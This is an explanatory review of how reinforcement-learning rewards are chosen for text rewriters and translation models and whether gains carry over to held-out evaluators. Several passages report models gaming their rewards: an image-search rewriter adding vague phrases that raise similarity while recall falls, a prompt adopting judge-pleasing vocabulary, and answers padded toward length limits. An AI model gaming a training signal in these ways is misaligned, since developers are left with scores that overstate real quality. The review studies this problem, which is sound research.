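# Choosing a reward for text rewriting by reinforcement learning, and whether the gains hold under other evaluators

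## Rewriting text by reinforcement learning, and what counts as transfer

Text rewriting means changing a text while keeping its meaning. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an instruction-following task in which the model changes a user's text to meet a stated requirement, ideally leaving everything else alone. Language models can do this from a prompt alone, but a developer who wants a particular kind of change more reliably can also train the model by reinforcement learning. The model produces rewrites, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only an estimate of what the developer wants, and there is usually more than one way to estimate it. A model that has improved on one score may be no better on another, or worse.

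Here, the rewriter is the language model being trained, also called the policy in the technical literature. The property is what the rewriting should change, such as simplicity or usefulness to a search engine. An evaluator is any formula, model or person that scores a text for a property. The training reward, or proxy, is the evaluator score that the rewriter is trained to increase.

Rewriting covers quite different tasks. One is simplification. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) trains a model to rewrite encyclopedia articles for language learners. For an elementary reader of English, "an aerial photography technique" becomes "a way of taking photos from the air". Another task is editing a text before machine translation. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2026), the rewriter turns the spoken phrase "x amount 30 days or whatever" into "a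 certain amount, 30 days or something". Without the edit, the translation model copied the English word "whatever" into its Chinese output.

One kind of rewriting changes a text's style but keeps its content. For example, *AuthorMix* (2026), by Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, rewrites "'I will,' he said; and instantly went off through a gate" as "'I will,' he muttered, and darted off through the gate". Another kind rewrites search queries. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026), by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, trains rewriters for several search engines. For BM25, an older method that matches keywords, the rewriter shortens a question about who Dwyane Wade plays for right now to something like "Dwyane Wade current team". Contriever, a neural search model trained on passages from Wikipedia, works better with text that resembles an encyclopedia entry,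 so for the question "Who wrote God's Plan?" the rewriter writes a short article about the song. The two rewriters are trained by the same method but with different evaluators, and they produce nearly opposite kinds of query.

### One step of training

Much of the recent work on rewriters uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares the rewards of several outputs for the same input.

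In each step, the rewriter samples a group of rewrites of one text. Jeong and colleagues used groups of eight, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. The evaluator scores each rewrite. The algorithm then computes each rewrite's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the rewrite's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rewrites with a positive advantage and lowers it in rewrites with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model.

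Suppose evaluator A scores four rewrites 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, so the standard deviation is √0.05, or about 0.224. Suppose also that evaluator B estimates the same property but ranks the four rewrites in the reverse order.

| Rewrite | Score from A | Advantage under A | Score from B | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
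| 1 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.2 | −1.34 |

With A as the reward, the model learns to write more like rewrite 4. Switching to B reverses the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so the model learns to write more like rewrite 1 instead. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *GRAPE*, derive the general rule that replacing every score r in a group with a × r + b leaves the advantages unchanged when a is positive and reverses all their signs when a is negative.

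The advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the scores within a group, so scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If a difference of one hundredth is just noise in the evaluator, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem with similarity scores, which tend to bunch together as training goes on. When every rewrite in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however bad the rewrites were. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) attributes this weakness to the method's dependence on spread in the scores.

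Lyu and colleagues use DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, and some older work on rewriting uses PPO. The point about order still applies, because all these methods make outputs more likely when they score above some expectation.

### The KL penalty and the score for meaning

Nothing in the step above stops a rewriter from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The usual restraint is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the rewriter's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Lyu and colleagues take the trained model's probability for the rewrite, divide it by the frozen copy's, and subtract β times the logarithm of that ratio from the reward. A rewrite that is ten times likelier under the trained model therefore has its reward lowered by about 2.3β. They say they do this to discourage nonsense that exploits weaknesses in the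 metric. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the training objective and sets β to 0.04. Some developers omit the penalty. *QueStER* (2025), which trains a query rewriter with GRPO, sets β to zero to encourage exploration.

The penalty measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour, not whether the change is harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can be enough to concentrate probability on an exploit close to that starting behaviour. A large change may lead to outputs that the evaluator scores accurately.

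The KL penalty also doesn't check whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning, so rewriters usually need a separate score for that. Jeong and colleagues match each source sentence with up to four consecutive sentences of the rewrite and score the match with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. The score is 1 if each side follows from the other, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They add this to separate rewards for easy vocabulary and for coherence. Thillainathan and colleagues instead take the geometric mean of a style score and a meaning score (the square root of their product). A rewrite with 0.9 for style and 0.1 for meaning would get 0.5 from an ordinary average but gets only 0.3 from the geometric mean, which makes it harder for a rewriter to earn a high reward by improving style while losing meaning.

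A model can also score well on meaning by copying the source. The untouched source text gets a perfect 1.000 on the measure that Thillainathan and colleagues use, so a model rewarded only for meaning could earn the maximum by returning its input. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from a reward that runs from 0 to 1 when the output is identical to the input but the reference answer is not. That study also needed a length penalty, because its main reward, SARI, counts overlap with a reference simplification, and padding the output made it more likely to include words from the reference.

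*RephQA* (2025) used readability as the reward for training a model to answer public-health questions, a task outside rewriting. The better of its two training methods cut the reading grade level of the answers by 41.4% on average, but their accuracy often declined.

### The kinds of evaluator

The scores mentioned so far come from very different instruments. Nearly all the evaluators in this literature belong to one of eight kinds.

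| Kind | How it arrives at a score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readability formula | Computes a school grade from surface features such as sentence and word length | Grade level in *RephQA* |
| Overlap with a reference | Counts the word sequences that a rewrite shares with a model answer | SARI in the Catalan study |
| Learned metric | Predicts human quality ratings, after training on such ratings | xCOMET, for translations, in Lyu and colleagues |
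| Reward model | Predicts which of two outputs a rater would prefer, after training on such choices | A model of how well an edit follows its instruction |
| LLM judge | Prompts a general language model to score or compare texts | Coherence from 0 to 100 in Jeong and colleagues |
| Rubric | Has a judge mark weighted criteria as met or unmet | "Keeps every dosage in the original" |
| Human rater | Reads the text and scores it, or picks the better of two | The human evaluation in Thillainathan and colleagues |
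| Success in a later task | Hands the rewrite to another program and measures the result | How high a search engine ranks the right passage, in Yuan and colleagues |

These instruments can give very different results for small changes of wording. For the question of whether it is possible to be white and Latino, Yuan and colleagues found that the rewrite "Can someone be both white and Latino?" scored 0.542 on their ranking measure with Contriever, while "Being white and Latino" scored 0.965. A person judging clarity would rate the two almost the same, and might well prefer the question.

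An evaluator's type, as labelled in the table, is also a poor guide to where its preferences came from, because evaluators of one type are often built from another. *Dr Genré* (Li, Nham and colleagues, 2025) trains a general rewriter for tasks such as fixing errors and livening up emails. Its reward combines a reward model for following the instruction, another for coherence, and a count of edits, weighted differently for each task. But both reward models learned their preferences from a larger language model's scores, so each is in effect a compressed LLM judge. The reward model in *RewriteLM* learned from outputs that rules had sorted into good and bad by entailment, amount of editing and length. Lyu and colleagues reward success in a later task, translation, but they measure it with a learned metric, subtracting the metric's score for the translation of the original from its score for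 the translation of the rewrite.

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Both take generated text as input and return a score that should match human preference. A reward model's score is used to train a model and a metric's score to evaluate it, but the same scorer can serve both purposes. BLEURT, for example, began as a metric of text quality and later served as a training reward. Yet the two research communities rarely read each other's work. In Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of the papers each field cited came from the other.

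To show that the separation has a cost, Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. The task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On English into Chinese, the metric was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. It did much worse on translations into English, where it was right 59% of the time from Chinese, against 77% for GPT-4o. The result therefore doesn't show that old metrics are better in general, but it does show that the benchmark's designers left out a strong competitor. In a second test, on whether a summary is faithful to its article, a metric trained for the task beat every prompted language model. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another only 73% of the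 time. This suggests that two evaluators can agree because they share habits, even when neither is right.

Even so, Gehrmann wants the two fields to stay separate because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A proxy may match human preference closely on ordinary text but differ from it in rare cases, and training can make those cases common. The law describes a tendency and has exceptions. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks texts correctly, so optimising it does no harm. (In GRPO the constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean.) An evaluator's errors do harm when they favour something the rewriter can learn to produce.

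### Transfer and its four outcomes

The natural precaution is to score the trained rewriter with a held-out evaluator, which measures the same property as the training reward but played no part in training. Thillainathan and colleagues use one model of style and one of meaning during training, then add a different model for each in their final tests. The added models are not used at all in training. Transfer is the extent to which a gain on the training reward also appears on the held-out evaluator. When the two share a scale, the transfer ratio is the gain on the held-out evaluator divided by the gain on the training reward.

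A test of transfer has to measure the same property that was trained. Training for readability lowered accuracy in *RephQA*, which is a real drawback, but accuracy is a different property. The test of transfer would be whether the answers also score as easier to read on another measure of readability.

Suppose a rewriter starts at 50 on both evaluators and training lifts it to 70 on the first. Four things can then happen on the second:

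- **Full transfer:** the held-out score also reaches about 70.
- **Partial transfer:** it rises by less, say to 58.
- **No transfer:** it stays at about 50.
- **Reversal:** it falls, say to 44.

Real results are usually harder to classify, because evaluators rarely share a scale. With Gemma3 27B as the translator, the rewriter of Lyu and colleagues raised the xCOMET score from 49.22 to 50.04. The training reward was a smaller version of xCOMET, so that gain alone would be weak evidence of transfer. They therefore also used GEMBA, a prompted language model that works on different principles. The GEMBA score fell from 8.73 to 7.36, where lower is better, and it improved for all six translation models they tried. This is transfer, but nobody can call it full or partial without a way to convert between the two scales, and the study had no human raters to judge how much the translations improved.

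Wahi reports a case where the gain did not transfer, although the optimiser revised only a prompt, not the model's weights. The revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve.

Query rewriting provides an unusually clear example of reversal. Zhang and colleagues trained a rewriter for image search, rewarding it for the similarity between its query and the target image, as computed by the search model. Average similarity rose throughout training, but Recall@1, the share of searches that ranked the right image first, fell sharply. The rewriter had learned to add vague phrases such as "atmosphere and mood", which brought the query closer to the target image but also to almost every other image. The paper explains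 this algebraically by writing the search model's numerical representation of each image as the sum of a part common to the whole collection and a part specific to that image. Generic words raise the query's similarity to the common part. That increase adds to the reward but cancels out when the search engine compares two images.

Wahi notes that the "true" reward in such comparisons is in practice another imperfect measure, so gains may fail to transfer because the held-out evaluator is flawed. Sometimes the two evaluators reward different things. Yuan and colleagues compared the queries that succeeded with different search engines and found them close in meaning, with distances typically below 2 on their scale, but far apart in form, with distances often above 20. They conclude that a rewriting strategy learned for one search engine does not reliably suit another, though distances between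 sets of queries are indirect evidence for that.

There are three views on how much this should worry someone choosing a reward. The most relaxed is that if the evaluator roughly tracks the property, training on it will improve the text and other evaluators will score it higher too. A more sceptical view is that the gains won't carry over to other evaluators, because training rewards whatever raises the score used in training, whether or not it has anything to do with the property. The third view is that developers should reward what the text achieves, such as a better translation or a correct search result, rather than anyone's verdict on the text itself.

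## The case that an adequate reward is enough

On the relaxed view, an evaluator can be inaccurate as long as its mistakes don't keep favouring the same kind of text. Training compares many thousands of outputs, so if a wrong score is as likely to help a given kind of output as to hurt it, the mistakes largely cancel, while the part of the score that tracks the intended property adds up. A developer could therefore use a cheap judge without losing much.

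The experiments behind this view used models that write code, answers or essays, and none trained a rewriter. The closest result for rewriters is still from Lyu and colleagues, whose gain on one translation metric also appeared on a different kind of metric.

### Errors that average out

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the idea on short Python programs, because running a program gives a nearly error-free reward that they could corrupt on purpose. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes. In the main experiment, they selected each group of programs with probability p and reversed every test result in the selected groups.

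A reward of r then becomes 1 − r. By the rule from *GRAPE*, this reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. A program therefore keeps its correct advantage with probability 1 − p and gets the opposite with probability p, which averages out at 1 − 2p times the correct value. With p at 0.2, the average push on the model is 60% as strong as it should be, but it points the right way. In the earlier example of four rewrites, using evaluator B instead of A in one group out of five would cut the expected advantage of rewrite 4 from 1.34 to about 0.80. Training would still favour rewrite 4. The signal disappears only when p reaches 0.5. (GRPO's clipping rule makes the effect on actual updates less tidy than this.)

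The results fit the argument. Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, passed 48.7% of the tests before training and 89.0% after training on clean rewards. With up to 20% noise in the rewards, the average stayed within one percentage point of that. At 30% noise it was 2.0 points lower, and from 40% upwards it dropped sharply. The experiments were small, and the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, the chance that a single program passed all its tests fell to 75.6%, from 81.4% with clean rewards, but the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts passed did not change.

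Reversing a whole group is a mild error because the programs in the group keep their relative spacing. Errors in single outputs can change which one looks best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 for whole groups, 0.863 for individual programs and 0.852 for individual test results. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

They also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704, still far above where it started but a much larger loss than random noise had caused. A likely reason is that a model tends to misjudge the same sort of program every time, and averaging does not remove such errors. The experimenters had drawn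 the artificial noise afresh whenever a problem came up. The averaging argument therefore covers only some of a real judge's mistakes, and only training with real judges can show whether the rest do much harm.

### Cheap judges for medical, legal and financial answers

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind and used more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Its models answer medical questions from the benchmark HealthBench, and legal and financial questions from the benchmark PRBench. Each question has its own rubric, which gives positive weights to good features and negative weights to faults. On HealthBench, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the judge marks as met, divided by the total positive weight. For example, if a rubric gives 10 points for one fact and 5 for another, and deducts 5 for a dangerous omission,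 an answer that includes only the first fact and makes the omission scores (10 − 5) / 15, or 0.33.

They first had 52 language models grade answers from Qwen3 8B and compared the verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, excluding one model that almost never gave a verdict. They then used 12 of the 52 as judges to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions, and the 8-billion model on the other two fields. They trained with GRPO and no effective KL penalty. Three frontier models that had not supplied training rewards (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained models' answers to new questions.

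Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open-weight model, did best overall as a judge. Across the three fields, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored on average 0.010 below the model trained with the best judge for each setting, and achieved 95% of the available gain over no training. Grading cost 98.8% less than with the reference judges. On medical questions, grading a thousand tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because of the difference in price per token. The result looks slightly better than it should for two reasons. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing how the trained models scored, and they never trained with a reference judge, so "best" means the best of the cheaper candidates.

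The strongest support for this view comes from the financial questions. Training with six of the eight judges tested on them produced models that scored 0.45 or 0.46, against 0.23 without training, although those judges' agreement with the references varied widely, from an F1 of 0.66 to 0.80. F1 is high only if the references confirm most of a judge's "met" verdicts and the judge also finds most of the references' "met" verdicts. Even training with LFM2 24B, a very weak judge with an F1 of 0.41, raised the score to 0.34.

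The choice of judge mattered more on the hard medical questions. The table shows seven of the outcomes, with scores averaged over the three reference judges.

| Training judge | F1 | 8B model | 4B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
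| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

LFM2 helped the largest model and harmed the two smaller ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens early in training to about one token. The Qwen3 8B judge is harder to reconcile with a simple threshold, because it had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, about 0.76, yet every model trained with it ended up worse than with no training. The training logs show poor or collapsed runs, and Plesner and colleagues could not establish why.

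Such mismatches may arise partly because F1 counts every criterion equally, whereas GRPO uses only the weighted differences between answers to the same question. In an exploratory analysis that excluded the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy explained about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model alone, with that judge included, the best single measure of agreement explained only about 10%.

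Choosing a judge mainly on price was risky. The researchers tried taking the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference at least 80% of the time. The average loss in score was 0.027, but on the medical set that mixes hard and ordinary questions it was 0.062, and the rule captured only 46% of the available gain. A judge that is adequate for one model also may not be adequate for a model of a different size. On the same mixed set, GPT-oss 20B raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.33 to 0.37 but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.29 to 0.26.

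The reference judges were held out of training, but they are also language models and may share preferences with the judges that supplied the rewards. Pairs of reference judges agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria, and two human experts found no errors in Claude's verdicts, though they checked only 50. Answers to the legal and financial questions also grew during training, from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit was cutting off 35% to 96% of answers, depending on the run. This happened with every training judge. Longer answers have more room to meet criteria, so the extra text may be useful detail or padding that none of the judges penalize. Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitation of the judges. They also did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so a difference of 0.010 between two judges could easily be chance.

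### Scorers and readers outside the training loop

*SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) trained models to imitate student essays, then checked the gain on scorers that had not been used to train them. The model receives an essay question and a set of target marks, such as 4 out of 6 for content and 2 out of 6 for conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation), and must write an essay that would earn those marks. The task has no source text to preserve, but it resembles rewriting for a reading level because the model must hit a chosen level instead of writing as well as it can.

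An automated essay scorer supplies the reward. For each trait, the reward is 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so a mark of 3 where the target was 2, on a scale from 1 to 6, earns 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The final reward is the average over traits. The researchers evaluated the models by the agreement between target marks and predicted marks, using a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. On the scorer used in training, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's agreement from 0.474 to 0.618.

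They then built two more scorers. With the first, which was based on a different kind of language model called DeBERTa, scores rose from 0.479 to 0.598. With the second, which had the same design as the training scorer but was trained on the test essays, scores rose from 0.501 to 0.647. All three scorers use the same scale, so the transfer ratio is 0.119 / 0.144, or about 0.83, for the DeBERTa scorer and about 1.01 for the other. These ratios are rough because the training scorer's figures are averages over five divisions of the data, while the other figures come from one.

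The two extra scorers took no part in training, but they aren't fully independent of the training scorer. The DeBERTa scorer learned from the same essays and human marks, and the other learned from different essays in the same collection. All three could therefore miss a feature of weak writing that the marks don't capture, and the error rates suggest that this happened. Real essays at the low end contain 1.04 grammatical errors and 4.22 spelling errors per 100 words. The model's versions had 0.16 and 1.01 before reinforcement learning, and 0.00 and 0.71 afterwards. Its error rates moved further from those of real students even as its agreement score for conventions rose from 0.317 to 0.460. Sentence structure became more realistic. A measure of how deeply sentences nest grammatically fell from 8.09 to 5.48, close to the 5.34 of real essays, so at least some of the gain can be measured without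 a learned scorer. No human readers judged whether the essays read like students' work.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did use human readers. Their judge is built on an unusually small model, Qwen3 1.7B. They give the model a question, an answer and one criterion, then read its internal activations with a simple classifier, called a probe, instead of asking it for a verdict. The probe is trained to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. Fitting it took 500 answers and about $2.43 worth of GPT-4o labels.

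Training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions with this probe as the reward raised its score from GPT-4o from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The confidence intervals for the two trained models overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the probe did about as well with much less computation. GPT-4o isn't an independent evaluator, because the probe was trained to imitate it.

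The human comparison is better evidence. For each of 100 questions, a reader saw answers from the original and the trained model in random order, without knowing which was which. The reader preferred the trained model's answer in 72 cases and the original's in 6, called 13 ties, and was unsure in 9. GPT-4o preferred the trained model in 80 of the same cases. People could clearly see the gain, but these readers belonged to the research team and had the reference answer and the rubric's headings in front of them, so they were judging by much the same standard as GPT-4o. The trained model also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. That test is independent of GPT-4o's preferences, though it measures correctness on a different task.

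Xie and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can train a worse model. A probe on Qwen3 8B matched GPT-4o's verdicts on a fixed set of answers slightly better than the probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model did, yet the model trained with it reached only 0.506. In eight groups sampled late in training, the larger probe scored every answer above 0.95, with almost no spread within a group, so GRPO had only tiny differences to learn from. An adequate reward has to keep distinguishing between the model's own outputs as they improve, and accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't test that.

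### Changing only the judge

A more direct test is to keep the task and the rubrics fixed and train with several judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *QUBRIC* with a 32-billion-parameter model that answers general questions. Their method also rewrites questions, but only to prepare training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all the results below, which cover difficult prompts and creative writing from the ArenaHard benchmark and a set of Chinese legal tasks.

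| Training judge | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Sonnet 4.6 is a held-out evaluator for the models trained with the two Qwen judges, but not for the model trained with Sonnet itself. That model, in the bottom row, comes last or ties for last in every column, whereas it should lead if the gains were mainly specific to the training judge. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet rewarded longer answers during training and more of those answers then hit the length limit, which may have hidden some advantage. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn only the quirks of their judge.

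The way Zhang and colleagues write rubrics probably helps judges agree. They try to put the expected content into the criterion, as in "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", so that the judge only has to check whether it is there. With a criterion like "scientifically accurate explanation", the judge has to work out what the explanation should contain. Four judges agreed better with a reference judge on the more specific criteria, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72 against 0.61, though the lower figure rests on only 59 judgments. For a rewriter, "keeps every dosage in the original" is similarly specific but "sounds natural" is not, so judges may be less interchangeable for fluency or style than they were in these experiments.

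The choice of reward still matters. In the main *QUBRIC* experiments, which used an earlier set of evaluation judges, training on the original open-ended questions with rubrics gave a score of 68.6 on the difficult prompts, while training on more specific questions and their rubrics gave 76.5. That difference is several times larger than any between judges in the table, so what the judge was asked to look for mattered more than the choice of judge. Replacing the rubrics with a general reward model lowered the score from 71.0 to 25.8 because the answers grew beyond the benchmark's length limit. Adding a length penalty raised it to 71.4.

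Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, report a smaller gain that shrank under another judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash marking each answer against a rubric. On 81 validation prompts, the average score from Gemini rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. They then sampled new answers from the original and trained models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The original model averaged 0.772 and the trained model 0.795, a gain of 0.023. The transfer ratio would be about 0.59, but the confidence interval for the second gain includes zero. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 under Gemini but only from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini.

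GPT-5.4-mini is a held-out judge, but it graded different answers than Gemini did. Rao and Callison-Burch had also chosen the best of ten saved versions of the model using the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the first gain. The gain would probably shrink somewhat on fresh answers even if Gemini graded those too.

Gemini 3 Flash did have a blind spot that averaging can't remove. In a separate test on chatbot replies, it judged 11 of 14 overlong replies to be the right length. The chosen version of the trained model didn't exploit this, since its answers were a third shorter than the original model's. But when training continued, Gemini's score fell to 0.629, well below its starting value. In this run, when training stopped mattered far more than which of the two judges was used.

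## The case that gains stay with the metric: translation and simplification

Much of the evidence for the sceptical view that gains on one evaluator won't carry over to others comes from machine translation. Researchers in that field have trained models on automatic scores for about a decade and have sometimes asked people to rate the results. Translation isn't strictly rewriting, but both tasks require a new text that keeps the meaning of the old one, and the two fields share many metrics.

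| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | How many word sequences in the output also occur in a reference translation |
| chrF | The same kind of overlap, counted in short sequences of characters |
| BLEURT | A neural network's estimate of how people would rate the output, given a reference |
| COMET | A similar estimate that also takes account of the source sentence |
| MetricX | A neural estimate of how serious the translation errors are, with or without a reference |
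| SARI | For simplification: how well the words that the output adds, keeps and deletes match a reference simplification |

### BLEU and BLEURT as rewards

The doubts go back at least to 2016, when *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* described models trained first on example translations and then by reinforcement learning, with the BLEU score of each sentence as the reward. From English into French, the reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of eight models working together from 40.35 to 41.16. Human ratings did not rise with it. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after.

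The researchers gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. Their other figures make the second reason quite plausible. A phrase-based system had scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the same raters, so moving from it to the unrefined neural models had added about 0.18 to the rating for each point of BLEU. At that rate, the 0.81 points from reinforcement learning would have added only about 0.14. The result therefore doesn't prove that the translations were no better, but it led the researchers to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

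By 2021, researchers had trained metrics such as BLEURT that matched human ratings better than BLEU did. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, used BLEURT as the reward. Their method was simpler than GRPO. The model produced ten candidate translations of a sentence, and training made the candidate with the highest BLEURT score more likely relative to the one with the lowest.

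| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

With BLEU as the held-out evaluator, three of the four gains reversed, and the Japanese score fell by eight points. Human raters did not see a comparable decline. Crowd workers compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese, 50 for each language and pair of models. They thought the BLEURT-trained model covered more of the content in 23% of cases and the original model in 17%. The trained model was also ahead on accuracy of meaning, by 24% to 22%, and the two tied on fluency at 21% each. For Japanese, the original model was ahead on meaning, but only by 29% to 26%.

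This is partly because BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. In one Russian example, the reference describes scientific achievements as "recent". The original model wrote "modern scientific breakthroughs" and the trained model wrote "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer in meaning, but neither adjective matches the reference. Shu, Yoo and Ha read 40 translations whose BLEURT score had risen sharply while BLEU fell, and judged 25 of them better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They were judging their own system, but the Russian example shows why a lower score on an overlap metric is not by itself evidence of a worse text.

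The human ratings don't show that BLEURT was the better reward, either. Models trained on BLEU gained less than one point of BLEU in every language, yet the workers preferred them to the originals on meaning by 26% to 16%, a wider margin than the BLEURT-trained models achieved. When the workers compared the two kinds of trained model directly, they slightly preferred the BLEURT-trained models, by 27% to 23%. Each of these percentages is based on about 150 sentences, so most of the differences amount to only a few sentences. The study does show that a large gain on a learned metric can bring a very small gain in human ratings.

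### Why a related metric is a poor check

A metric can mislead in this way without reinforcement learning. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. They studied interference from using a metric to filter training data and from using one to choose among a model's candidate translations.

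Filtering training data with a metric did little harm. The researchers trained small models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on random data. For English into Chinese, filtering with a metric related to COMET raised COMET from 76.78 to 79.28 and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57.

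Choosing among candidates distorted the scores much more. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 translations of each sentence, and the program kept the one that a metric rated as closest, on average, to the others. The results for English into Chinese were as follows. (For MetricX, lower is better.)

| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary output | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
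| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

In this language direction, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score and slightly lowered the BLEURT score, and selecting with BLEURT did the reverse. In the other three directions, all the neural metrics agreed, and MetricX scores improved under both selections even in this one. Usually, the neural metrics rose together while the overlap metrics fell. This could mean that the translations had improved in ways that overlap metrics can't detect, as with "latest", or that the neural metrics share a bias.

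Pombal and colleagues checked how often COMET and chrF agreed on individual sentences. They first compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement made without optimizing for any metric. The two metrics agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared ordinary output with the COMET-chosen translations, agreement dropped to about 63%, and many more sentences improved on COMET while getting worse on chrF. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. A gap of that size between two systems would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

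Replacing chrF with human scores showed the same distortion, so at least part of the gain on COMET was false. The distortion also appeared at WMT24, an annual translation competition, where a system that used COMET to choose its outputs ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people.

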